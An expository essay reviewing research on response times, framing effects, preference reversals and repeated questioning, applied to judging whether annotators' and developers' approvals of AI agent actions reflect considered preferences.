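People often answer differently when they face the same choice repeatedly. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the fact that we can't conclude they prefer the option they choose more often without an assumption about the noise in their answers. Suppose an annotator sees the same pair of replies on ten days. On six days A seems better by 1 point, and on four days B seems better by 5 points. The annotator picks A 60% of the time but values B more highly by 1.4 points on average.

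Response times can rule out such cases if people decide faster when the difference seems larger at that moment. The annotator in the example would pick B quickly and A slowly. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the fractions of A choices and B choices that the person has made by time $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person values A at least as highly as B on average if

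$$p\,F_A(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

By any deadline the analyst picks, the person must have chosen A at least as often as B. Suppose someone chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, and makes 20% of the A choices and 60% of the B choices within two seconds. Those early A choices make up 14% of all answers, and the early B choices make up 18%. B is ahead, so the condition fails and the analyst can't conclude anything. If the person had made only 30% of the B choices by then, they would make up 9% of all answers, and the condition would hold at that deadline.

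The proof assumes that larger momentary differences produce faster answers, so an answer that arrives by a certain time reflects a difference of at least a certain size. If A leads at every deadline, then differences of any given size or more favour A at least as often as B. Adding up A's lead over all sizes gives the average difference, which therefore can't favour B. The proof holds for any noise distribution.

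Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, analysts can sometimes use response times to rank two options that a person has never compared. For example, someone who picks Z over X slowly but Z over Y quickly probably prefers X to Y, because the slower choice suggests a weaker preference for Z. The exact test compares particular percentiles of the response times, not their averages. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair of options, analysts can predict how often the person would choose X over Y.

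However, all of this assumes that quick answers come from strong preferences. The habitual approver in the earlier example has no preference, yet passes the test because they say yes more often than no by every deadline. The theorem is useful for dealing with noise when people are weighing the options, but it can't establish that they are.

### Is generosity intuitive?

Psychologists and economists have argued most about fast answers in research on generosity. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported experiments with public-goods games. In a typical game, four strangers each receive 40 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor. Each player earns most by keeping everything, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.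 People who decided faster contributed more, which the researchers took as a sign that people are generous by intuition and become selfish when they think.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that a fast answer isn't necessarily intuitive, even though intuitive answers may be fast. If an experiment makes generosity attractive, most people will find the generous choice easy and make it quickly. If it makes generosity expensive, selfish choices will be the quick ones.

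To show this, they had 175 people play the game at three rates of return. The middle one matched the original game.

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half contributed | Slower half contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

At the lowest return, the faster half of players were more selfish than the slower half, and at the highest they were more generous. The difference at the middle return could be due to chance. If speed revealed a general intuition to be generous, the faster half should have given more in all three games.

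Krajbich and colleagues found the same problem in another experiment, in which 25 people chose between selfish and generous ways to divide money. Selfish choices were faster, at 2.8 seconds compared with 3.1 for generous ones, but this didn't show that selfishness is intuitive. The participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so it was the easy choice on more of the questions. When the researchers compared choices with a similar strength of preference, the difference in speed disappeared.

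The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. If most of an agent's commands are safe, even careful users will approve faster than they refuse, so fast approvals don't show that approving is a reflex.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied in a commentary under the same title. They agreed that researchers shouldn't label an answer intuitive just because it was fast, and said that many dual-process theorists had already warned against this. But they argued that response times can still show when people start to deliberate. In the studies they cite, participants guess someone's profession from a description of the person and statistics about their group. For instance, Paul might sound like a doctor but come from a group made up almost entirely of nurses. People typically go with the description, but in one study they took about five seconds longer to do so when the statistics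 pointed the other way, which suggests that they had noticed the conflict.

Pennycook and colleagues concede that a model like drift-diffusion can also explain this delay, since conflicting evidence slows the running total. They think it has more trouble explaining what happened when they made the statistics less extreme, with 700 people in 1,000 belonging to the likelier profession instead of 995. The delay shrank for people who went with the stereotypical description but not for those who went with the statistics. In their view, anyone who chooses the statistics must first override the stereotype, which takes equally long in both versions, while some people who follow the stereotype never notice a conflict, especially when the statistics are less extreme. This explanation is plausible, but the competing model might also fit the results with some adjustment.

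A useful way to detect considered answers is to compare response times on two versions of a question that differ only in whether there is something to notice. A user who takes longer to respond when a routine-looking command contains an unusual file path has probably noticed the path, even if they approve the command.

### Changing how long people think

Experimenters can also control thinking time. If they randomly assign some people to answer quickly and others to wait, the two groups should start with similar preferences, so any difference in their answers should come from the thinking time.

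In one experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, people who had to decide quickly contributed 8.6 percentage points more than people who had to wait. Researchers later ran 21 replications and found a difference of −0.37 points, which is practically zero.

About two-thirds of the people under time pressure in these replications missed the deadline. Among people who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.4 points more. But excluding everyone else undermines the random assignment, because those who answered in time may have found the choice easier and may have been more generous all along. Comparing everyone is fairer, although it will understate any real effect because so many people took longer than intended.

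Later experiments tried to enforce the time limits better, with conflicting results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that time pressure made people more generous, and describes this as the first such finding by researchers independent of the original team. None of 12 earlier independent studies had found it. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* points out that participants in the usual design can think as long as they like on the instruction screen before the ten-second clock starts. When its experiments put the time limit on the instruction screen itself, people cooperated less. A meta-analysis cited by De Neys estimated that limiting deliberation increased generous choices by 3.1% on average. Any general effect seems to be small, and its direction is still uncertain.

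A small average change could hide larger individual changes if some people become more generous on reflection and others more selfish. The two-response method can detect this because each person answers the same question twice. They start with the first answer that comes to mind, usually under a tight deadline or while remembering something else, such as a pattern of dots. The memory task, which psychologists call cognitive load, makes it harder to deliberate. They then immediately see the question again and can take as long as they want to give a final answer.

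Psychologists have used the method on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10. In the experiments, most people who finished with the right answer had already given it under pressure, although on the traditional dual-process account they would first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves. De Neys reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas and for choices between generosity and selfishness. He says people rarely switch after deliberating.

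De Neys concludes that there is no solid evidence that any one type of answer comes only from slow thinking. He allows that people sometimes reach an answer only by deliberating, for instance when a problem is entirely new to them and no intuition comes to mind, but he considers this the exception on the classic problems. He cites a large study of reasoning problems in which preventing deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. Thinking time helped, but people still got most of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

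One objection is that people might deliberate briefly before their first answer. De Neys accepts that nobody can rule this out, since dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds deliberation takes. But tighter deadlines and heavier loads generally didn't change the results. People might also repeat their first answer just to be consistent, which would make changes rarer than if they came to the question fresh.

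If these results carry over to consent, people would give many of their quick answers even after thinking. But participants in these experiments at least look at the question, because it is short and they know the researcher wants an answer. A developer at the hundredth prompt may not look at all, and the experiments show only that people often need little time to think once they have taken in a question.

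### Is slow thinking a different process?

If considered answers came from a distinct mental process, they might show a characteristic pattern of choices and response times. Forst and Glöckner (2026) looked for such a pattern in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. They asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw whether four experts expected each stock to do well, and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told about half the participants to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the others to take their time and reflect.

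The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice and the spontaneous group 5.6. Reflection improved the choices slightly, with 91% matching the statistically best answer compared with 87%. But the researchers found no sign that the groups used different strategies. In both groups, most participants best fit a model in which people weigh all the evidence in parallel until it forms a coherent picture. Fewer fit models in which people apply rules step by step. The parallel model predicted times and confidence better in the reflective group than in the spontaneous one.

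An average of 5.6 seconds leaves time to reflect, so the spontaneous group may not have answered purely on intuition. This is a common problem with response times. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* notes that the faster of two groups may still be slow enough to be deliberating. With about 65 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in strategy.

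A larger study points the same way, though. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) compared 249 people who differed in how well they resist tempting wrong answers in puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The more reflective people made better choices, but the same model best described both them and the less reflective people. The more reflective people seemed to use the same process more consistently.

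If considered and unconsidered answers differ mainly in how much checking a person does, there may be no number of seconds at which an answer becomes considered. Analysts can still look for answers that came too fast for any checking.

### Using response times in practice

The most reliable check compares the response time with the time needed to read the question. An annotator comparing two 300-word replies needs nearly two and a half minutes to read them at 250 words a minute, and more than a minute to skim them at twice that speed. If the answer comes after ten seconds, the annotator has not read both replies in full.

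People sometimes have a good reason to answer before they could have read the text. One reply may be obviously in the wrong language, a developer may recognise a familiar command by its shape, and someone who always refuses cookies has no need to read another banner. So when the check shows that a person hasn't read the text, the analyst still has to ask whether they needed to. The check can't show that someone did read it, because a slow answer may mean they were doing something else.

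Analysts can also check whether a person slows down on harder questions. In the drift-diffusion model, a careful respondent with a threshold of 1 takes 0.48 time units to make a clear choice ($v = 2$) and 1.00 to decide a toss-up ($v = 0$). A careless respondent with a threshold of 0.3 takes 0.08 and 0.09 for the same choices. A person whose times barely change between easy and hard questions is probably not weighing them. This change is more informative than average speed, since some people read faster or know the subject better. To measure it, analysts need separate evidence of which questions are hard, such as how often other people disagree about them.

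People also speed up with practice, so a fair comparison uses answers that the same person gave at around the same stage. An annotator who takes half as long on the hundredth pair as on the first may have become bored or learned what to look for. If the annotator still slows down for difficult pairs, learning is the more likely explanation. The same caution applies to the decision times that researchers record when people approve an AI agent's actions.

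Startled answers are harder to identify from response times alone. A developer who cuts off all access within a second of seeing a red warning would fail a reading-time check, and so would one who approves the hundredth command without looking. An analyst would have to look at the prompts to tell the two apart. An unfamiliar, alarming message suggests a startled answer, while a long run of similar prompts suggests a reflexive one.

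All of these checks become weaker once people know about them. Annotators who learn that their employer rejects quick answers can wait before they click, so a slow answer may not mean they read anything. Similarly, software that forces users to wait before they can approve a command gives them time to read it, but they can spend that time looking at another window.

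## What does it show when new wording changes the answer?

The reframing test is harder to game than a timing check, because someone who sees only one version of a question can't adjust their answer to match the other version.

An agent might ask a developer for permission to "delete these 40 of the folder's 90 files", and on another occasion to "keep the other 50 files in the folder and delete the rest". Both requests lead to the same result, so a developer with a settled preference should, by definition, answer them alike. If the developer approves one and refuses the other, at least one of the answers doesn't express a settled preference. The different answers don't show which one, or that the developer was careless.

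### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about the lives each programme would save, and another of 155 read about the deaths.

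| Description | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. Tversky and Kahneman explain the change with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further life adds less to the feeling than the one before. Suppose the feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 scores 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a two-thirds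 chance of 600 deaths scores −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this reversal. Tversky and Kahneman also saw it in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians. They cite a study in which several hundred clinic patients made hypothetical choices between drugs for headaches, high blood pressure and chest pain. Most patients avoided risk when the descriptions mentioned benefits and took risks when the descriptions mentioned harms. Patients who had the condition did not differ significantly from those who didn't.

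### Do the two versions say the same thing?

A changed answer is inconsistent only if the two versions are equivalent, and those in the disease problem may not be. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive, and might take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. If so, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, and switching is reasonable. People also pick up hints from a speaker's choice of words. A doctor who talks about survival rates may seem more hopeful than one who talks about deaths.

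If missing information fully explained framing effects, they should disappear when both versions state every outcome and probability. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments comes close to testing this. One in ten participants played for real money.

In the one-step version, people chose between a 25% chance to win $30 and a 20% chance to win $45. In the two-stage version, the game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Before it began, people chose what they would get if it continued: a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Since 80% of 25% is 20%, both versions offered the same chances of the same prizes. Yet 74% chose the $30 in the two-stage version, compared with 42% in the one-step version. People seem to have treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of winning it.

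Missing information can't explain that difference, but it may explain part of the result in the disease problem, where the wording is more ambiguous.

### When the same person sees both versions

These experiments compared separate groups, so they don't show which people's answers depended on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave both versions of the gamble, along with a related question, to another 205 people, this time without real money. Their published counts can be rearranged as follows.

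| | Chose $30 in the one-step version | Chose $45 in the one-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $30 in the two-stage version | 29 | 83 |
| Chose $45 in the two-stage version | 21 | 72 |

About half of them, 104 people, gave different answers to two equivalent questions in the same session. Some would probably have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same. The 21 people who moved in the unexpected direction give a rough idea of how many. If a similar number of the 83 who moved in the expected direction did so by chance, the wording changed about 60 people's answers.

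Tversky and Kahneman say that people with a definite preference are usually unaware of other ways to word the question. They want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but when their answers conflict, they often don't know which one to give up.

Sometimes comparing the answers shows which one to trust. In another experiment, 150 people each faced two choices at once. They could take a sure $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and they could accept a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3% did the opposite. But the popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular one gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people were shown the combined odds and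 amounts, all of them chose it.

Here the second wording corrects an arithmetic mistake, but the disease problem contains no such mistake. Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem learns that their answers conflict, but not whether to be cautious or take the risk.

### Choosing and pricing

Preferences can also depend on the kind of answer people have to give. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later price each one separately. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a small chance of a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

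In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes an experiment that he and Lichtenstein ran at a Las Vegas casino with 25-cent chips. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both gain 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% of players, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet, wanted more for the long shot. Knowing which bet a player chose therefore barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

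This inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at $2 and the long shot at $4. An experimenter could sell the player the long shot for $4, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $2. The player would be left with neither bet and $2 less, and the experimenter could start again. Slovic reports that some people kept to the pattern even when it exposed them to such trades.

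Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times. He had also bid on each bet three times, and each time he bid more for the one he didn't choose: 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 each time for the safer bet. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, he said yes when asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If the researchers had only asked him to choose, even repeatedly, his preference would have looked settled.

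Some economists suspected that the experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed 13 objections and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were bargaining when they set prices, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of participants, which at most made reversals less frequent.

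Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, worked out where the inconsistency comes from by adding a sum of cash between the two prices. The player described earlier, who prefers the safer bet but values it at $2 and the long shot at $4, would be offered $3 as an alternative to each bet.

- If the player takes the $3 over the long shot, the $4 price was too high compared with the player's own choices.
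- If the player keeps the safer bet and turns down the $3, the $2 price was too low. A player can make both errors.
- If the player prefers the long shot to $3, and $3 to the safer bet, the choices themselves run in a circle, since the player also prefers the safer bet to the long shot.

Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. In the other 90%, prices disagreed with choices, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choices, and the choices could be the less accurate of the two.

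Tversky and colleagues argue that the prices are high because people who have to answer in dollars give more weight to the dollars a bet could pay. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. In an experiment that Slovic describes, the rate fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. So the form of the answer seems to matter, although something else must cause the remaining reversals.

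### Are preferences there before the question?

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. They look for reasons rather than consulting a complete list of preferences in their heads, and different questions bring different reasons to mind.

In a road-safety experiment, 67% of people asked to choose between two programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. In a direct choice, "it saves more lives" is a good reason and easy to defend. To fill in the missing number, people had to decide how much money a life is worth, which many of them had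 probably never done.

However, researchers chose many of these questions because they expected them to produce inconsistent answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic looked for pairs of bets that would produce reversals, and the two casino bets have the same average payoff. A reversal rate of 40% in such pairs is weak evidence of how often people would reverse an easy choice. People who are almost indifferent might also switch at random, but that can't explain why nearly everyone priced the long shot higher when only about half had chosen it.

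Slovic cites two market experiments that eliminated reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may have built a consistent preference because inconsistency was penalized. The results fit both explanations. The re-asking test addresses what people do when they can reconcile their conflicting answers without such penalties.

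If preferences are constructed, someone who asks for consent helps to shape the decision as well as record it. Slovic describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that when patients share medical decisions with their doctors, the doctor helps to form the patient's preference by choosing what to explain and how to put it. MacLean thinks doctors should recognise their influence, avoid domination, and talk with patients more than they normally do, rather than go back to deciding for them.

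### What can an analyst still infer?

A cautious approach is to trust only the choices that don't depend on how the options are framed. Economists normally infer that someone who chooses X when Y is available prefers X to Y. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose a stricter rule. Roughly, X ranks above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, so the rule never overrules a choice. They show that, under weak assumptions, these rankings can't be circular, so an analyst can use them to judge which outcomes are better for someone.

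In the disease problem, someone who picks the certain programme under both descriptions ranks it higher. Someone who switches has no ranking, so the rule can't be used to choose a programme for them. Withholding a ranking is honest, but it leaves out the people whose outcome depends on how the designer words the question. The rule is also hard to apply, because analysts usually see each person answer under only one description.

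Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, developed a method that needs only one answer per person. Suppose a company wants to use its customers' data for advertising and randomly divides them into two groups. In one group, the company may use the data unless the customer objects, and 70% allow it. In the other, the company may use the data only if the customer opts in, and 40% allow it.

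Suppose also that the default never pushes anyone away from itself. Customers who opt in have then chosen X against the frame, so they would also have chosen X under the other default. They make up 40% of customers. Similarly, the 30% who object when X is the default would never choose X. The remaining 30% follow whichever default they get. Among the 70% who choose consistently, the share who prefer X is

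$$\frac{40\%}{40\% + 30\%} \approx 57\%$$

The calculation doesn't show what the other 30% prefer. The share of all customers who prefer X could be anywhere from 40%, if none of that 30% do, to 70%, if all of them do.

The same method works for the disease problem. The percentages imply that 22% of students would choose the certain programme under either description, 28% would always gamble, and half would change their answer with the wording. Among the consistent students, 44% prefer the certain programme, so neither the 72% who chose it under one description nor the 22% who chose it under the other is a good guide to what they want.

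### When the assumptions fail

Goldin and Reck rely on four assumptions, and each can fail.

The frame must not change what people want. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't inconsistent, because the season is a good reason to choose differently. A default could also be a good reason, if people read it as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened with automatic pension enrolment at the company that Madrian and Shea studied. If employees who weren't enrolled automatically had taken the new default contribution rate as advice, they might have moved to it, but they did not. Those employees did shift towards the default fund, however, which suggests that some took the company's advice about where to invest, if not about how much.

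The groups must also be comparable. Random assignment ensures this, but a company that changes its default only for new customers might be comparing two different kinds of people.

Next, people who choose the same option under both frames must actually prefer it. This fails if they make the same mistake under both. For example, some employees may refuse to join a pension plan under either default because they care too little about the future.

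Finally, the frame must push everyone it affects in the same direction. Some customers might distrust defaults and do the opposite, opting in when the default is to refuse and objecting when the default is to allow. The calculation would wrongly count them as consistent. The table gives the results for the advertising example if some customers behave this way.

| Do the opposite of the default | Always X | Never X | Follow the default | Consistent customers who prefer X | All customers who prefer X |
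|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 57% | 40–70% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 30–80% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 67% | 20–90% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 10–100% |

All four rows fit the observed figures of 70% and 40%. So without the last assumption, the analyst knows only that at least 57% of consistent customers prefer X, and that between 10% and 100% of all customers do.

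We can check how much this matters using the people who answered both versions of Tversky and Kahneman's gamble. In the two-stage version, 55% chose the $30, compared with 24% in the one-step version. From these totals alone, Goldin and Reck's calculation would suggest that 70% of people were consistent and that 35% of those preferred the $30. In fact, only 49% gave the same answer twice, and 29% of those chose the $30. The calculation is right that most consistent people preferred the gamble on $45, but it greatly overstates how many people were consistent.

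### What about the people who follow the frame?

For the pension plan, Goldin and Reck estimate that 63% of employees are consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and that 78% of these prefer to join. But the consistent employees may differ from the rest. In demographic groups where a larger share of employees were consistent, a larger share of the consistent employees wanted to join. Goldin and Reck therefore compared employees of similar age and pay and the same sex and race. Assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees within such a group are equally likely to want to join, they estimate that 71% of those who follow the default prefer to join, as do 75% of all employees.

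That assumption could be wrong too. People may follow a default because they don't care much either way, and then their preferences will be more evenly split. When Goldin and Reck modelled this, their estimate of the share who prefer to join fell to 56% among those who follow the default and 69% among all employees. A majority prefers joining under both methods, but its size depends on why people follow the default.

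Another suggestion is to change how easily the frame sways people, for instance by varying the time they have to decide. Suppose the customers in the advertising example were in a hurry, and that a similar group with more time allows the data use 55% of the time when it is the default and 45% when it isn't. In this group, 45% always choose X, 45% never do, and 10% follow the default. Extra time has made another 20% of customers consistent but raised the share who always choose X by only 5 points, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer X. This calculation assumes that extra time doesn't change what people want and never makes anyone easier to sway.

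All these methods rest on the assumption that people who follow the frame already have a preference. Slovic's work casts doubt on that. If the customers construct their preference from whatever the screen makes prominent, extra time may lead them to form a preference rather than reveal an existing one. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some researchers would draw conclusions only about the 57%.

### The habitual yes

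The reframing test is designed to detect answers that depend on the frame. It can't detect people who give the same answer under every frame without considering the question. Suppose that half of the 40% who always choose X in the advertising example simply agree to everything. Excluding them leaves 50% of customers who are consistent and have thought about the question, with 20% for X and 30% against. The result changes from 57% in favour to 60% against, although the observed answers are the same.

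Some changes to a prompt can reveal particular habits. Swapping the buttons will expose someone who always clicks the left one, and asking "Should the agent stop?" will expose someone who says yes to any question. But a developer who looks for the approve button every time will approve the deletion whether the prompt mentions the 40 files that will be deleted or the 50 that will be kept.

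## What does asking again show?

Asking again can also fail to detect habit, because a developer who approves everything will approve the same command again next week. But someone with no opinion has no particular reason to give the same answer twice, so repeating a question should at least expose non-attitudes. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, used this idea in 1964 to estimate how many voters had real opinions.

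### Settled and unsettled voters

Researchers at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the debate that followed, reports correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their position, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin each time.

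Converse doubted that many of the changed answers came from voters changing their minds for good reasons. The overall split of opinion barely moved, so converts in one direction would have had to cancel out converts in the other almost exactly. Answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the link.

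Converse therefore proposed that voters fall into two groups. Settled people always give the same answer, and unsettled people answer at random each time. On a yes-or-no question, an unsettled person has a 50% chance of changing their answer, so if $u$ is the share of people who are unsettled, the share who change is

$$c = \frac{u}{2}$$

If 20% of answers change, 40% of people are unsettled. On the typical question in the Michigan survey, where 35% changed sides, 70% would be unsettled.

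Many people with no settled opinion pass the test. In the 20% example, 60 of every 100 respondents are settled and another 20 are unsettled but repeat their answer by luck, so a quarter of those who pass have no opinion. Asking a third time leaves ten lucky people, or one in seven of those who have been consistent throughout, and asking a fourth time leaves five, or one in thirteen.

The model can also be tested. Anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must be unsettled, so their second answer should not predict their third. People who repeated their first answer are a mixture of settled and unsettled, so their second and third answers should correlate more strongly than average. Converse checked this on a question about whether the government should leave areas such as housing and electric power to private business. The model predicted correlations of 0 for the first group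 and 0.47 for the second, and the actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, perhaps because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

Unsettled people may also lean towards one answer. If they say yes with probability $q$ each time, they change their answer with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is largest, at 50%, when $q$ is 50%. Someone who approves by habit 95% of the time changes their answer only 9.5% of the time and will usually look settled. So if all the changes come from unsettled people, a 20% rate of change means at least 40% of people are unsettled, and possibly many more.

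### Unsettled people or unclear questions?

Smith describes work by Achen, Erikson, and Pierce and Rose, who blamed the questions instead. They argued that most voters have stable opinions, and that their answers vary around those opinions because the questions are imprecise. The item on housing and electric power is a likely example, because someone who wants private power companies and public housing could sincerely answer it either way.

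Smith thinks that both sides draw the line too sharply, since opinions range from firm through weak and confused to non-existent. But there is separate evidence that some survey answers reflect little or no real opinion. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it. In a Gallup poll from the same period, 96% of people gave an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, although 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced. The Gallup result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can care about balancing the budget without knowing whether it is balanced.

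A better test compares people who answer the same questions but differ in how much they know about the issue. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, did this with 475 Americans who answered four questions on economic policy in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the four answers raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. Averaging reduces random variation whatever its source, including people who answer at random, so this kind of improvement does not prove that the questions were at fault, though defenders of the public often cite it as proof.

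The researchers then checked whether people knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each issue. Among those who got all four right in both years, the correlation was 0.88. Among those who got none right, it was 0.36, even after averaging. Everyone heard the same words, so bad wording can't easily explain this difference unless it confused only the less informed. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability lies in people's opinions, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Other political scientists still find much more stability.

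However, stable answers aren't always considered ones. Freeder and colleagues point out that people who know their party's position may adopt it, or repeat it because it is the first thing that comes to mind. Such people would give the same answer in every interview without having weighed the policy.

### Changing an answer on purpose

Converse's model treats a changed answer as a sign that the person has no opinion. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found another explanation by telling people they were about to see the same question again.

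Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 75% chance of paying $1.90 and otherwise paid $3.85, while the riskier one paid $0.80 or $4.70 with equal chances. In the first part of the experiment, each question came up several times, separated by other questions, and the students weren't warned that questions would repeat. In a later part, the students saw each question three times in a row, and the instructions told them so.

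90% of students changed their answer to at least one question when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did when the repeats came in a row. Forgetting, a change of mood or new information can't explain the second figure, since only moments had passed. Most of those who switched said afterwards that they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

The students switched almost only on what Agranov and Ortoleva call hard questions, where neither bet was clearly better. On each of these, between a third and a half of students gave different answers to the three repeats in a row, compared with at most 6% on the easy questions. This makes it less likely that they switched because they thought the experimenters wanted variety. In a short version with stakes ten times higher, half of the participants still switched.

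The students were more likely torn than indifferent. Each bet was better in one respect, and they didn't want to commit to either. If they had been indifferent, they should have switched most when the two bets were worth nearly the same to them, but differences in value explained little of the switching. Also, 29% of students paid a small fee at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them, which an indifferent person has no need to do. Switching between the bets didn't hedge their risk the way dividing savings does, because the experimenters paid out on only one randomly chosen round. A student who mixed answers still ended up with a single bet, picked by chance.

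A torn person and a person with no opinion can therefore produce the same string of answers. Converse suggested telling them apart by making one option slightly more attractive. Someone who is evenly torn should move towards it, while someone who isn't engaging with the question will keep answering at random. For example, if an agent offers to back up a folder before deleting it, a developer who was torn about the deletion will approve it more often.

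Speed gives a further hint, since Konovalov and Krajbich found that people were more likely to reverse choices they had made slowly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to find non-attitudes among AI annotators. But here too, an annotator who switches between two good replies may have read both carefully.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

The re-asking test hides the first answer. Researchers can also show people two of their own answers that conflict and ask what they want to do about the conflict. Because people can see both answers, the revised answer is more likely to be a considered one.

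In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Each investment determined how much they could spend every year from age 65. Some pairs of questions presented the same investment in two ways, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the combined odds. When a student's choices didn't match, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both questions or to choose differently. The student could then change one choice, both or neither.

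Students might have taken a question like this as a hint that something was wrong and changed their answers just to please the researchers. As a check, about half of the pairs they saw were already consistent. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices and only 1.9% of their consistent ones. The question alone therefore didn't make them change answers indiscriminately, although they may have inferred from it which ones the researchers considered wrong.

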